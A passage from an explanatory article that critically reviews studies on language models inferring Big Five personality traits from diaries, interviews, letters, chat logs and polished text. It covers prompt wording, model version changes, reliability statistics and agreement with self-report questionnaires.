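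The team measured success with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the true cases and is usually right when it reports one. They looked for experiments that scored at least 0.5 on both "present" and "absent". This is a low threshold, since guessing by coin toss would score about 0.5 on each if half the writers had the trait. Only 13 of the 135 experiments met it, six with the short prompt and seven with the long one. The most balanced result was Mistral's for agreeableness on Facebook, at about 0.6 for both answers.

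The wording of the prompt had large effects. Phi-3 gave no usable answer for at least 80% of the essays with the short prompt, but always gave one with the long prompt. The long prompt also made models more likely to answer "present", so they correctly identified more people who had a trait but wrongly attributed it to more people who did not. Models may have favored "present" because the long prompt described at length what should count as "present" but gave only a list of adjectives for "absent".

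The prompts also differed in ways that make the models hard to compare. GPT-4's instructions counted a moderate level of a trait as "present", while the open models had a short prompt to judge only whether the text expressed the trait. The open models also had to judge the content of the text and not the person, because many models refuse to assess people. That is a different task from judging Ruth's personality.

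All five models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their accuracy is little evidence of how well the newest ones perform. Sensitivity to prompt wording is still worth testing in any model. If a team rewrites its prompt halfway through a project, the share of writers it labels as extraverted can change even if the writers themselves have not changed.

### When the model changes

A provider can replace a model without changing its name. Suppose the model gives Ruth's messages a 3.4 for extraversion in March and her newer messages a 3.9 in September, but the provider updated it in June. The increase might come from a change in Ruth, from what she happened to write about or from the update, and you can't tell which from the two scores. A repeat test run in March would measure only the old model's consistency.

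Rathje, Mirea and colleagues (2024), in *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, had three successive OpenAI models label the same English tweets as positive, neutral or negative. Agreement with human labels fell from an F1 of 0.685 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.633 for GPT-4 and 0.615 for GPT-4 Turbo, possibly because the newer models labelled neutral tweets positive or negative more often. The newer models did better at recognising emotions such as anger and joy. This was not a personality test, and the versions had different names, but anyone tracking mood through an unannounced switch between them would have seen more neutral tweets labelled positive or negative, even though the tweets were the same.

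Lin recommends recording the provider, model, version, date and settings, and keeping the exact prompts and raw answers. Some providers offer dated versions, such as the gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 that Zhu and colleagues used in 2026, which are safer than a general model name. It also helps to rescore a fixed set of reference texts every month or so. If their scores change, the model has probably changed, and texts scored earlier can be compared with new ones only after they are rescored. A team that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the same version for as long as it likes.

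### A repeat test on 50 texts

Suppose a team wants to know whether its extraversion scores repeat. It takes 50 texts by 50 people, similar in length and kind to those it will judge later. It writes two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and runs each five times on every text with each of two models, starting a new session every time. That makes 50 × 5 × 2 × 2, or 1,000 requests. The team also counts refusals and unusable answers, because leaving them out without saying so can make a model look better than it is.

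In this invented example, the variance of single scores is 0.85, and it has four parts:

- 0.50 comes from differences between texts that show up with both models and both wordings.
- 0.20 comes from the two models reading particular texts differently.
- 0.10 comes from the two wordings affecting particular texts differently.
- 0.05 is chance variation from run to run.

For instance, if only the wording changes, the shared part is 0.50 + 0.20 = 0.70, and the ICC is 0.70 / 0.85, or 0.82. Averaging five runs cuts the part due to chance from 0.05 to 0.01.

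| What changes | Agreement of single scores | Agreement of five-run averages |
|---|---|---|
| Only the run | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| The wording | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| The model | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| The wording and the model | 0.59 | 0.62 |

If agreement between runs is low, the team can average more runs. Low agreement between wordings means the score partly reflects the phrasing, and averaging several wordings will help more than extra runs. Choosing the wording with the best figures on these 50 texts would be a mistake, since it may suit only those texts. Lin advises refining a prompt on one set of texts and testing it on another.

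Low agreement between models is harder to fix, because the test doesn't show which model is right. Only outside evidence, such as questionnaires, can help with that.

These figures are consistency ICCs. If the second model scores everyone 0.4 points higher, the variance between the two models' averages is 0.08, and the absolute-agreement ICC for the five-run averages drops from 0.74 to 0.67 (0.60 / 0.89). A team that uses a cut-off, such as flagging everyone above 4, needs the absolute-agreement ICC. The estimates are also quite uncertain, since a correlation of 0.74 on 50 texts has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.58 to 0.84.

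Agreement between runs is the easiest of these figures to raise, because the runs differ only by chance. Setting the temperature to zero raises it without improving the judgments. Even a program that scored extraversion by counting the letters in a text would have an agreement of 1, the maximum.

In the Italian data, Gemini's scores were steadier across repeat runs than GPT-4o's on all five traits, but GPT-4o's scores, averaged over both years, agreed slightly better with self-report on four of them. Gemini's agreeableness scores had a repeat-run ICC of 0.98, but their correlation with self-report was 0.13 when both years were averaged.

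## Comparing the scores with questionnaires

As an outside check on a model's scores, researchers usually compare them with the writer's own answers to a personality questionnaire. Wright et al. and Zhu et al. both made this comparison for people talking about their own lives, and got very different results.

### Two studies that disagree

Wright and colleagues used two samples, with more than 160 people in total according to the University of Michigan. One group spoke their stream of thought aloud. The other kept a daily video diary, which Ringwald and colleagues describe in a later paper on the same participants. The 108 diarists, aged 18 to 40, spent about a minute a day describing what happened in the most significant event of their day, who was there, how they behaved and how they felt. Each recorded about 15 entries of 120 words over two or three weeks, so a model had roughly 1,800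 words per person.

The models' scores matched or beat benchmarks from three kinds of earlier research: ratings by people who know the person, repeated short self-ratings during daily life, and models trained specially for the task. Averaging the seven models' scores gave the best agreement.

Ringwald and colleagues also had six models rate five kinds of psychological problem, such as anxiety and low mood, from the diaries. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own daily ratings of those problems, which covered the same days as the diaries. The average correlation was 0.28 with a questionnaire that participants had filled in at the start of the study. The 0.42 figure is easy to mistake for a Big Five result.

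Zhu and colleagues analysed the 518 of their 555 interviews that had complete BFI-10 answers. Interviewers asked people to list what they had done the day before, describe a difficult situation in their life and how they were coping with it, and recall one bad and one good event from the past two weeks or so. Four models then rated each speaker on the five traits. The correlations with self-report below come from *Supplementary Analyses and Materials for Benchmarking Personality Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) and are for the plain prompt without reasoning.

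| Trait | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-5 mini | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.06 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.07 | 0.02 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| Openness | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Extraversion | 0.04 | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.05 |

With 518 people, the 95% confidence interval for the highest correlation runs from 0.17 to 0.33, and chance could produce any correlation within about 0.09 of zero. Only conscientiousness therefore shows a clear relation in all four models. The models also predicted answers to the ten separate statements, with correlations from −0.18 to 0.27. The highest was for "tends to be lazy".

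Some of the study's other measures look much better. Zhu and colleagues sorted scores into low, moderate and high, and counted how often a model was no more than one category away from the participant. A model that rates everyone "moderate" would always meet this standard. Llama always met it for three traits when it reasoned first, but its correlations with that prompt were all between −0.05 and 0. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, never rose above 0.11 for any model or trait.

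### What noise does to a correlation

Part of any gap between a text score and a questionnaire score comes from noise in both. Marengo and colleagues corrected for noise in the questionnaire, and the same correction can be extended to noise in the text scores. The correlation r is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. If the noise in each set is unrelated to everything else, it does not change the covariance on average, but it increases both standard deviations, so r shrinks.

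Without the noise, a measure with reliability R would have a variance R times as large and a standard deviation √R times as large. Replacing both standard deviations in the formula for r with these smaller ones gives:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of text score × reliability of questionnaire)

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.30, the text scores have a reliability of 0.5 and the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8. The product of the two reliabilities is 0.40, its square root is 0.63, and the corrected correlation is 0.30 / 0.63, or about 0.47.

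The 0.47 figure estimates how closely the two measures would agree if researchers had unlimited text and an unlimited questionnaire. It does not make existing scores more accurate. Ruth's score comes from a measure that correlates with the questionnaire at 0.30, so 0.30 is the relevant figure for judging it.

The corrected correlation also depends heavily on the reliability assumed for the text scores. Repeat-run stability is the wrong measure to use because it counts the temporary effects of a busy week as signal. A stability of 0.95 would give a corrected correlation of only 0.34, while a text reliability of 0.2 would give 0.75. A researcher can therefore make a weak result look strong by assuming that the text scores are very noisy. The correction also magnifies sampling error. With 100 writers, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.30 is 0.11 to 0.47 before correction and 0.17 to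 0.74 after it, even if both reliabilities are known exactly.

The formula also doesn't account for shared noise. If people talk and fill in the questionnaire in the same session, as in the interviews, a bad mood can lower both sets of scores. This makes the observed correlation too high as a measure of lasting traits, and the correction raises it further.

Some published figures are corrected but not labelled as corrected. Ringwald and colleagues got their correlation of 0.42 from a statistical model that separates people's average levels from day-to-day variation before correlating them. They estimated the reliability of the language models' scores at 0.70. If that estimate applies to averages over the whole diary period, adjusting for it alone would lower the correlation to about 0.35 for the raw scores.

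### Explaining the gap

The ten-item questionnaire explains little of the difference between the two studies. In their 2026 follow-up, Zhu and colleagues estimated the BFI-10's reliability in this sample from how well its two statements per trait agreed. The estimates ranged from 0.43 for openness to 0.69 for conscientiousness. Correcting for this unreliability raises the best correlation from 0.25 to 0.30 and the one for openness from 0.02 to 0.03. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini also reached 0.72 with the same questionnaire.

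The cleaning of the transcripts looks more damaging. Zhu and colleagues report that they removed punctuation and "stopwords", a standard list of common words that includes "I", "the" and "not". "I did not enjoy the party" would become "enjoy party", and a model could easily misjudge the speaker. But GPT-5 mini did no better in the follow-up, when they gave it the transcripts in conversational form with the interviewer's questions left in. Its correlation for conscientiousness was 0.16, compared with 0.20 before. The benchmark's supplement also has a sample of GPT-5 mini's reasoning that quotes a speaker as "nervous the first time we hung out". The filter should have removed several of those words, so at least some runs probably used the full sentences.

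Averaging several models' scores would not close the gap either. In the interviews, the models' trait scores agreed with one another at about 0.65. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging the scores of four such models would multiply their typical correlation with the questionnaire by about 1.16. For conscientiousness, that would raise the average correlation from 0.21 to 0.24, slightly below what GPT-4.1 mini achieved alone. For extraversion, averaging would not help because the typical correlation is about zero.

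Model strength could matter more. The two OpenAI models in the benchmark are small versions, and the DeepSeek model is distilled, meaning it was trained to imitate a larger model. Ringwald and colleagues used six larger commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But the much older GPT-3.5 reached 0.27 on Facebook updates in the study by Peters and Matz, so a weak model does not have to score near zero. Running the strongest current models on the same interviews would settle this.

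A correlation of 0.40 in 108 people has a 95% interval from 0.23 to 0.55, and the group that recorded streams of thought was probably about half that size. The true correlations could therefore be higher or lower than those Wright and colleagues found, but samples of these sizes are very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.40 when the true one is near zero.

The prompts were also worded differently. Wright and colleagues had their models answer as the person. Zhu and colleagues tried something similar with the ten statements, but their prompt, printed in the earlier preprint, asked for scores based only on what the speaker expressed and defined a 3 as "neutral or unclear". A 3 could therefore mean that someone is average or that the transcript had no evidence either way.

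The studies also collected their words differently. Zhu and colleagues suggest that people talking freely reveal more than people answering set questions. But the diarists also answered set questions, and the larger difference may be that each diarist spoke on about 15 days, so one bad day made up a small part of the text, while each interviewee spoke only once. The interview questions also steered people towards the hardest parts of their lives, and a firefighter describing fires will sound different from a student describing exams even if their personalities are similar.

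The most likely of these explanations seem to be how the text was collected and how strong the models were. But the interview study's questionnaire data also has oddities that could lower every correlation in the table above.

### Checking how the answers were coded

For two of the ten statements, all four models' scores correlate negatively with self-report. For "is outgoing, sociable", the correlations are between −0.02 and −0.06, well within chance. For "has few artistic interests", they range from −0.01 to −0.18, and two of the four are too far below zero to dismiss as chance.

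A simple scoring mistake can produce a negative correlation. "Has few artistic interests" counts against openness, so scorers reverse the answers. If someone had reversed only the participants' answers, a 5 would mean an artistic person in their data and an unartistic person in the model's, and a real correlation of 0.18 would appear as −0.18. The correlation also needs checking because the preprint's results table labels this statement "is full of energy", while its text and prompt use "has few artistic interests". If the participants had answered one statement and the models another, the correlation would be meaningless.

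However, reversing the sign for these two statements would still leave weak correlations, at most 0.18 for one and 0.06 for the other. Agreeing with "tends to be lazy" or "tends to find fault with others" also lowers the trait score, and those statements have some of the highest correlations in the study, so nobody reversed the whole set by mistake. The interviews may contain little about art. Three of the models, given the same transcripts, agreed with one another on the statement about art at only 0.02.

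The trait averages are harder to explain. The participants averaged 2.74 for conscientiousness and 2.63 for agreeableness, both below the midpoint of 3, although most people rate themselves well above it on these traits. In the Czech study described below, 62% of participants rated themselves high on agreeableness and 6% rated themselves low. Zhu and colleagues also found that the models gave roughly 200 fewer low scores than the participants did on several statements, including "does a thorough job". Taken literally, this means that about 200 of the 518 adults said they do not do a thorough job.

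One possible explanation is that the participants judged themselves harshly, since many were ill, injured or under stress. The other is a scoring error in one or more of the five earlier studies whose data Zhu and colleagues pooled. A whole group's answers can't have been reversed on every statement, because about 400 of the 518 participants gave themselves a high score for "has an active imagination", which looks normal. But an error could have affected only certain statements, or the order of the columns.

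Such an error would matter because reversed scores cancel out correct ones when they are pooled. If the true correlation were 0.30 and 40% of people's scores were reversed, the pooled correlation would be about 0.30 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 0.06. The error would also help to explain why the fine-tuned model did best on conscientiousness (0.72) and agreeableness (0.63), the two traits with the strange averages. If the model was partly recognising which group a speaker belonged to, it could also have learned which groups had reversed scores. Another method in the follow-up, which represented each transcript as a list of numbers and fitted a simple formula to them, reached 0.58 for conscientiousness after training on only 82 people.

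This is a suspicion based on summary figures, and real differences between firefighters, patients and students could produce the same pattern. Averaging the answers to each statement separately for the five groups would probably show which explanation is right. Until someone does this, the near-zero correlations are weaker evidence against language models than they would normally be with a sample of 518.

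Several papers use these interviews, so they are not independent confirmations. In *Evaluating LLM Alignment on Personality Inference from Real-World Interview Data*, Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) found that no method they tried exceeded 0.26. But they used the same 518 people, and their plain-prompt figures for GPT-4.1 mini are identical to the benchmark's.

### Results from other kinds of text

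In *Can LLMs Assess Personality?*, Matšenas, Lello and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash interview each participant in 20 short conversations, four for each of five traits, on topics such as a recent mistake or the last time someone asked them for help. A second model read all 20 transcripts and scored the traits. The participants then filled in a 50-item IPIP questionnaire. The second model's scores correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.58 for extraversion, 0.46 for openness, 0.44 for neuroticism, 0.42 for conscientiousness and 0.38 for agreeableness.

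These correlations are good, but they come from only 33 participants, and the team had hoped for 100. The 95% interval runs from 0.30 to 0.77 for the correlation of 0.58, and from 0.04 to 0.64 for the correlation of 0.38. Everyone also had 20 conversations with the model about their habits before answering the questionnaire. They may have answered in line with what they had just said, which would raise the correlations.

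Matšenas and colleagues make two further claims that their data do not support well. They call the methods statistically equivalent for three traits because the average scores did not differ significantly. A sample of 33 people can easily miss a real difference, and two methods can have the same average while ranking people in opposite orders. They also report that participants rated both sets of results about equally accurate, at around 4 out of 5. But people tend to accept vague, pleasant descriptions of themselves, so these ratings are evidence of how much they liked the profiles rather than of accuracy.

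Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2024), in *Can ChatGPT read who you are?*, tested GPT-3.5 on texts at the short end of the range. Their 155 Czech participants, chosen to match the population by gender, age and education, each wrote four letters of 180 to 200 words: a job application, an invitation from a holiday, a complaint and an apology. Each participant and someone close to them (the "partner") filled in a 44-item questionnaire about the participant. The team also trained two university graduates with no psychology background on the Big Five and had them rate each letter. The model scored the letters with four versions of the prompt, and the team averaged five runs of each.

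| Trait | Partner | Two human raters | GPT-3.5, four prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.70 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.04 |
| Agreeableness | 0.20 | 0.10 and 0.02 | 0.09 to 0.10 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.13 and 0.15 | 0.02 to 0.16 |
| Neuroticism | 0.42 | 0.00 and 0.01 | −0.01 to 0.05 |
| Openness | 0.42 | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.06 to 0.09 |

The figures are rank correlations with self-reported personality. The people who read the letters did no better than GPT-3.5, which suggests that the letters contained little information about personality. The model did somewhat better on some pairings of trait and letter type, such as conscientiousness from holiday letters (0.25 to 0.33) and agreeableness from complaints (0.21 to 0.28). But five traits, four kinds of letter and four prompts give 80 combinations, so these higher correlations may be due to chance.

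Derner and colleagues nevertheless concluded that ChatGPT was competitive with the human raters and often better, largely because its scores were closer to self-report on average. Most of that advantage comes from avoiding extreme scores. For agreeableness, the model's root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight, was between 0.94 and 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 4. The human raters' errors were 1.26 and 1.35, and even the partners' was 1.03. Giving every writer the sample average of 2.73 would have produced an error of 0.82, lower than any of these.

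The model's scores were also flattering. Of the 168 letters by people who called themselves introverted, the model rated between 0 and 13 as introverted, depending on the prompt. Flattering scores lower the measured error when most people in the sample rate themselves favourably.

The table below lists these results with the earlier ones. The rows differ in the length and spread of the text, the questionnaire and the model, so their order is not a ranking of methods.

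| Study | People | What the model read | Correlation with self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | More than 160 | Streams of thought, or about 15 daily diaries | Matched or beat the benchmarks |
| Matšenas and colleagues | 33 | 20 guided conversations | 0.38 to 0.58 |
| Ringwald and colleagues | 108 | About 15 daily diaries | 0.42 with daily ratings, 0.28 with a questionnaire; psychological problems, not the Big Five |
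| Peters and Matz | 1,000 | 200 Facebook updates | 0.29 on average |
| Marengo and colleagues | 1,214 | Two years of Facebook posts | 0.13 to 0.23 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 518 | One interview | −0.11 to 0.25 |
| Derner and colleagues | 155 | One letter at a time | −0.01 to 0.16 |

The figures in the middle of this range, around 0.2 to 0.3, come from the largest samples. The higher figures come from studies with far fewer people, who produced text in answer to questions about themselves, often over many days. The smaller samples and the type of text may both help explain the difference. Training also affects agreement with self-report. In *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, agreement rose as the scoring was tailored more closely to the task, and zero-shot models did worst.

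### Whether self-report is the right yardstick

All these correlations treat the person's own answers as the standard. Derner and colleagues defend this by citing earlier work, and their case is reasonable. Ruth has watched herself for decades and knows about feelings she never writes down. The questionnaires are also reliable, and psychologists have studied them extensively.

Matšenas and colleagues object that such a test is circular, since nobody can observe true personality directly and a questionnaire is just another self-description. In their follow-up, Zhu and colleagues similarly describe language-based scores as predictions of how people rate themselves, not as direct measurements of personality. Suppose Ruth gives herself a 2 for extraversion because everyone else in her choir is louder, while a model that reads her messages gives her a 4. In the comparison, this counts as the model's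 error. Even if the model judged Ruth's personality more accurately than she did, comparing its scores with her self-reports could never show it.

Ringwald and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement to the model using broad general knowledge to interpret whatever people choose to mention, while people draw on a lifetime of private experience to answer a fixed set of questions. In their study, people's own ratings of antagonism (hostile or manipulative behaviour) reflected more immoral, impulsive and distressed behaviour than the model's ratings did. People seem not to mention such behaviour when talking about their day, but will admit to it on a questionnaire.

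How much low agreement matters depends on what the score is for. If the score is meant to replace a questionnaire, agreement with the questionnaire is the right test, and 0.3 is a poor result. If it is meant to show how someone behaves, the questionnaire and the model are both imperfect measures, and both should be tested on how well they predict something neither measured.

Ratings by other people are one such test. The University of Michigan's announcement says that the models' scores often matched self-ratings better than friends' or family's ratings do, but it also says that the study did not test the models against friends or family. The comparison is with benchmarks from other research. Derner and colleagues had partners' ratings of the same people, and the partners agreed with self-report far better than GPT-3.5 did, especially on extraversion. The partners had a large advantage, since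 they knew the writers well and the model had about 200 words at a time. The researchers did not report how well the model agreed with the partners. If a model matched the partner's rating where the partner and the writer disagreed, it would be detecting something that self-report misses.

Wright and colleagues report that the models' scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, which the university's announcement lists as emotions, stress, social behaviour, and whether people had received a diagnosis or sought treatment. In the later study of the diaries, trainee clinical psychologists interviewed the participants at the start. The models' ratings of negative affectivity, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood that is close to neuroticism, correlated at 0.54 with the interviewers' ratings of the same trait. The correlations were 0.28 for detachment (withdrawal from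 others) and 0.32 for disinhibition (impulsive or careless behaviour). They were below 0.15 for antagonism and for anankastia (rigid perfectionism), but people's own daily ratings did no better on those two.

This is the best evidence so far that text scores capture more than how people tend to answer questionnaires, but it is not fully independent of what people say about themselves. A diary that mentions a therapist reveals that the writer sought treatment, and someone who describes a stressful day will probably also report stress that evening. A clinical interview, too, relies mostly on what the person says. A harder test would be whether text scores improve predictions of later events, such as changing jobs or the end of a relationship, when researchers already have the questionnaire answers. The university's announcement lists such outcomes, including relationships and career success,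 as open questions.

### Whether the five scores are five different things

A model's scores can correlate with questionnaire scores on every trait even if the model is measuring only one thing, such as cheerfulness. Suppose it gives cheerful writers high scores for extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness, and low scores for neuroticism. Cheerful people tend to rate themselves that way, so the correlation for each trait could look respectable. To detect this, researchers correlate every model score with every questionnaire score, not just the one for the same trait. Here is an invented example with two traits.

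| | Questionnaire extraversion | Questionnaire neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| Model's extraversion score | 0.30 | −0.35 |
| Model's neuroticism score | −0.28 | 0.32 |

The model's extraversion score is more closely related to how calm people consider themselves than to how outgoing they consider themselves, so the 0.30 and the 0.32 alone are not enough to show that both scores work. Psychologists call a measure's ability to distinguish between traits discriminant validity.

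Ringwald and colleagues checked whether model scores for psychological problems correlated most strongly with the matching human measures. Every model score correlated most strongly with its counterpart in people's daily ratings of themselves. Several model scores correlated more strongly with a non-matching score on the questionnaire from the start of the study. People's own daily ratings showed the same problem, so the questionnaire may be partly responsible. Similarly, the models' ratings of disinhibition correlated at 0.32 with clinical interviewers' ratings of disinhibition, but at 0.50 with the interviewers' ratings of negative affectivity.

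There is less evidence on the Big Five. When Matšenas and colleagues grouped their scores by similarity, the conscientiousness score from the conversations was grouped with extraversion instead of with the questionnaire's conscientiousness score. The study had 33 people, so this could be chance. The flattering scores for the Czech letters are also a reason for caution, because a model that tends to score people favourably on every trait may be responding to one general impression of the writer.

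The prompt may make this worse. Derner and colleagues asked about one trait at a time, while Zhu and colleagues asked for all five in a single answer. Since a model's earlier output affects what it writes next, a high first score could pull up the others. Asking about each trait in a separate session removes that influence but takes five times as many requests. Separate sessions will not help if the model forms the same general impression of the writer each time.

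## What happens when the topic or setting changes

A model's general impression of a writer also depends on the topic. Suppose Ruth spends an afternoon writing a curt complaint to her energy supplier, an email full of figures about mistakes in a colleague's budget, and a post about a week in Portugal with friends, which names six people. A model that scored the texts separately would probably find her least agreeable in the complaint, most conscientious in the email and most extraverted in the post.

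### How the topic gets into the score

The same words convey a text's subject and its style, so a model has no simple way to judge one without the other. Researchers who try to work out who wrote an anonymous text have the same difficulty. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of their work, quotes one team's conclusion about measures of writing style: "many stylometric variables are actually discriminating topic rather than author." The survey also covers an experiment on embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent texts. In nine of the twelve models tested in French, changing the topic changed a text's numbers more than changing the style did, and the pattern was clearer in English.

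Personality scoring has the same weakness. In *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, Dolan (2025) describes research in which some models scored well by spotting where writers mentioned their own personality type, a method that would not work on Ruth's complaint.

*Automatic Extraction of Personality from Text* (2019) took a model trained mostly on forum posts and tested it on 186 cover letters by people who had also filled in a Big Five questionnaire. R² was below zero for all five traits, which means the predictions were worse than giving everyone the average score. For agreeableness it was −4.56, so the squared errors were about five and a half times as large as they would have been using the average. One possible explanation is that the model rated every polite applicant as very agreeable, but R² can't show whether it did.

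### Topics people choose and topics they are given

Removing the topic altogether would be a mistake, because what people choose to write about partly reflects their personality. Ruth chose to tell her friend about the choir party when she could have written about the news or her garden, which is some evidence that she likes company.

When a researcher asks someone to write a letter inviting a friend on holiday, the letter's friendliness comes from the assignment. Each participant in the study by Derner and colleagues wrote letters on the same four topics, including a complaint, so only the way they complained could reveal their personality. Giving everyone the same topic makes the comparison fairer, because a topic that shifts everyone's scores equally doesn't change their ranking. But the shift can still affect cut-offs. An agreeableness cut-off of 4 that works on holiday letters might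 pick out hardly anyone from their complaints.

Ruth's letter to the energy supplier falls between the two. She wrote it because the bill was wrong, and most people with that bill might have done the same. A dozen complaints to different companies in a year would be better evidence that she is quarrelsome. Comparisons are least reliable between people whose jobs determine what they write about, such as a complaints handler and an events organiser, because the model may be scoring their jobs rather than their personalities.

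### Accuracy by kind of conversation

Conversations with chatbots cover many topics, and the user usually picks them. For *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) collected 62,090 ChatGPT chats from 668 people, about 93 each. The participants lived in the United States and the United Kingdom and took a standard personality test. The researchers sorted the chats by subject and trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, to choose one of three classes for each trait.

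Accuracy was better than random in multiple cases, but not all. The best-known result is for extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline. This is a relative gain, because 44 percentage points above a one-in-three guess would be 77%, and the highest accuracy for any trait was 61%, according to Desmarais in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*. A 44% relative gain over a one-in-three guess gives 48%. If the baseline was instead always choosing the most common class, it would be somewhat above a third, and the accuracy would be higher. Accuracy for extraversion in these chats should therefore lie between 48% and 61%, so the model still chose the wrong class in roughly four to five cases out of ten.

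News reports differ on which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais names agreeableness and emotional stability (low neuroticism), with conscientiousness the weakest, while RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) names extraversion and neuroticism. Desmarais may be ranking traits by raw accuracy and RBC-Ukraine by improvement over the baseline. If 55% of people fall into the same class for agreeableness, a model can be right 55% of the time by always guessing that class. RBC-Ukraine also reports that chats about religion made conscientiousness easier to infer. Both report that longer chat histories gave better results.

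These figures support the idea that some subjects reveal more about a trait than others, but they don't isolate the effect of the subject. People who discuss relationships with ChatGPT may differ from those who only ask it to fix spreadsheets. The 44% is also the best result from many pairings of trait and subject, so it would probably be lower in a new sample. The model was trained on other users' test scores, so its results don't show how well a zero-shot model would do.

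### What the other person asks

The setting matters too. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested this in an experiment, which also produced the 0.45 figure for questioning the writer. The study recruited 600 Americans and kept 566 in the final sample. Each person exchanged 15 messages with a chatbot built on GPT-4, without knowing the purpose of the study, and then filled in the BFI-2.

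The team randomly instructed the chatbot to work out the user's Big Five traits without letting them notice, to get to know the user as if they had just met, or to be a helpful assistant. Separately, they told half the participants to chat as they would with a new acquaintance and the other half to use the chatbot however they liked. GPT-4 then scored each transcript three times, and the team averaged the scores. The table gives the correlation between these scores and self-reports, averaged across the five traits.

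| Chatbot's instruction | Users told to have a conversation | Users free to do as they liked |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the user's personality | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Get to know the user | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| Be a helpful assistant | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The number of messages was the same throughout, so the large differences between rows are most likely due to what the chatbot asked about. The instructions given to users made little difference, though with about 94 people in each group, any single correlation could be off by about 0.2 in either direction. Correlations also varied between traits, from 0.25 to 0.64 in the assessment conversations and from about zero to 0.21 in the assistant conversations.

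The assessment conversations may have done better partly because users answered the BFI-2 in line with what they had just told the chatbot, which could also have happened in the study by Matšenas and colleagues. Still, the bottom row is the best guide to how well a prompt would score ordinary chat logs. A correlation of 0.12 accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people. GPT-4 is an old model, and a stronger one might infer more from the same logs, but it can't recover information they don't contain.

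People also could not easily tell that they were being assessed. They found the assessment conversations as natural, pleasant and engaging as the ones in which the chatbot only tried to get to know them, and they rated the plain assistant worst for naturalness.

*Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, by Andrew Speer, Takudzwa Chawota and colleagues (2026), found that written answers to open questions gave more valid scores when the questions were aimed at a particular trait than when they were general, because the answers contained more material relevant to the trait. Someone asked "Tell me about yourself" might describe their garden, while "Tell me about a time you had to finish something dull" prompts them to write about conscientiousness.

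Zero-shot scoring did worst in that study and fine-tuned models did best, but every method had some validity. When the researchers trained models to predict ratings of the answers themselves, the correlation averaged 0.83. So a trained model can reproduce a judgment of what a text contains quite well, but using the text to predict how the writer answers a questionnaire is harder.

Some evidence suggests that questions don't need to target personality. Li (2026), in *The Effect of Prompt Construct Relevance*, scored personality from chatbot conversations in which 133 people had discussed their vocational interests. The scores were about as consistent between the two halves of a conversation as scores from questions about personality, and agreed about as well with self-report. But people who say they would hate selling things or love planning have already revealed a good deal about their extraversion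 or conscientiousness. With 133 people, the study could also have missed a moderate difference between the two sets of questions. Li's result suggests that any question that gets people talking about their own preferences may work, but it gives little reason to trust scores from writing such as budget emails.

### Writing that a model has polished

Ruth may also ask a chatbot to tidy her complaint before she sends it, and the text then reflects the chatbot's style as well as hers. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects judgments of the writer. They collected texts by people whose traits they knew from questionnaires and asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini to rewrite them, for example by rephrasing the text or correcting its grammar. They then compared how well classifiers trained on the original texts predicted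 the writers' traits from each version.

For personality, the average F1 fell from 0.658 on the original texts to 0.602 on the rewritten ones. Guessing would have scored 0.514, so polishing removed nearly two-fifths of the classifiers' advantage over chance. The rewritten texts also made authors seem more open, more agreeable and less extraverted than they were, with the largest shift in extraversion. Some links between words and traits disappeared, including the one between long words and openness. The meaning barely changed, so Ruth's polished complaint could include everything she wanted to say and still make her seem quieter and kinder.

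The agreeable slant fits how chatbots describe themselves. In Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?*, seven models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 people did. AI assistance also changes human readers' impressions of a writer. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), readers judged the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs to be better educated, richer and more alike.

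Sourati and colleagues' classifiers had never seen polished text, so a better-prepared judge might be able to correct for polishing. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, tested this for qualities of single messages, such as rudeness and distress, rather than for personality. After Llama 3.1, a small open model, polished the messages, a classifier kept only 42% of its ability to rank them by toxicity. Retraining it on polished messages recovered 39% of the loss. Telling a language model that the text had been polished closed only 6% of the gap. Polishing had made messages that differed in hostility nearly identical, so no reader could tell them apart.

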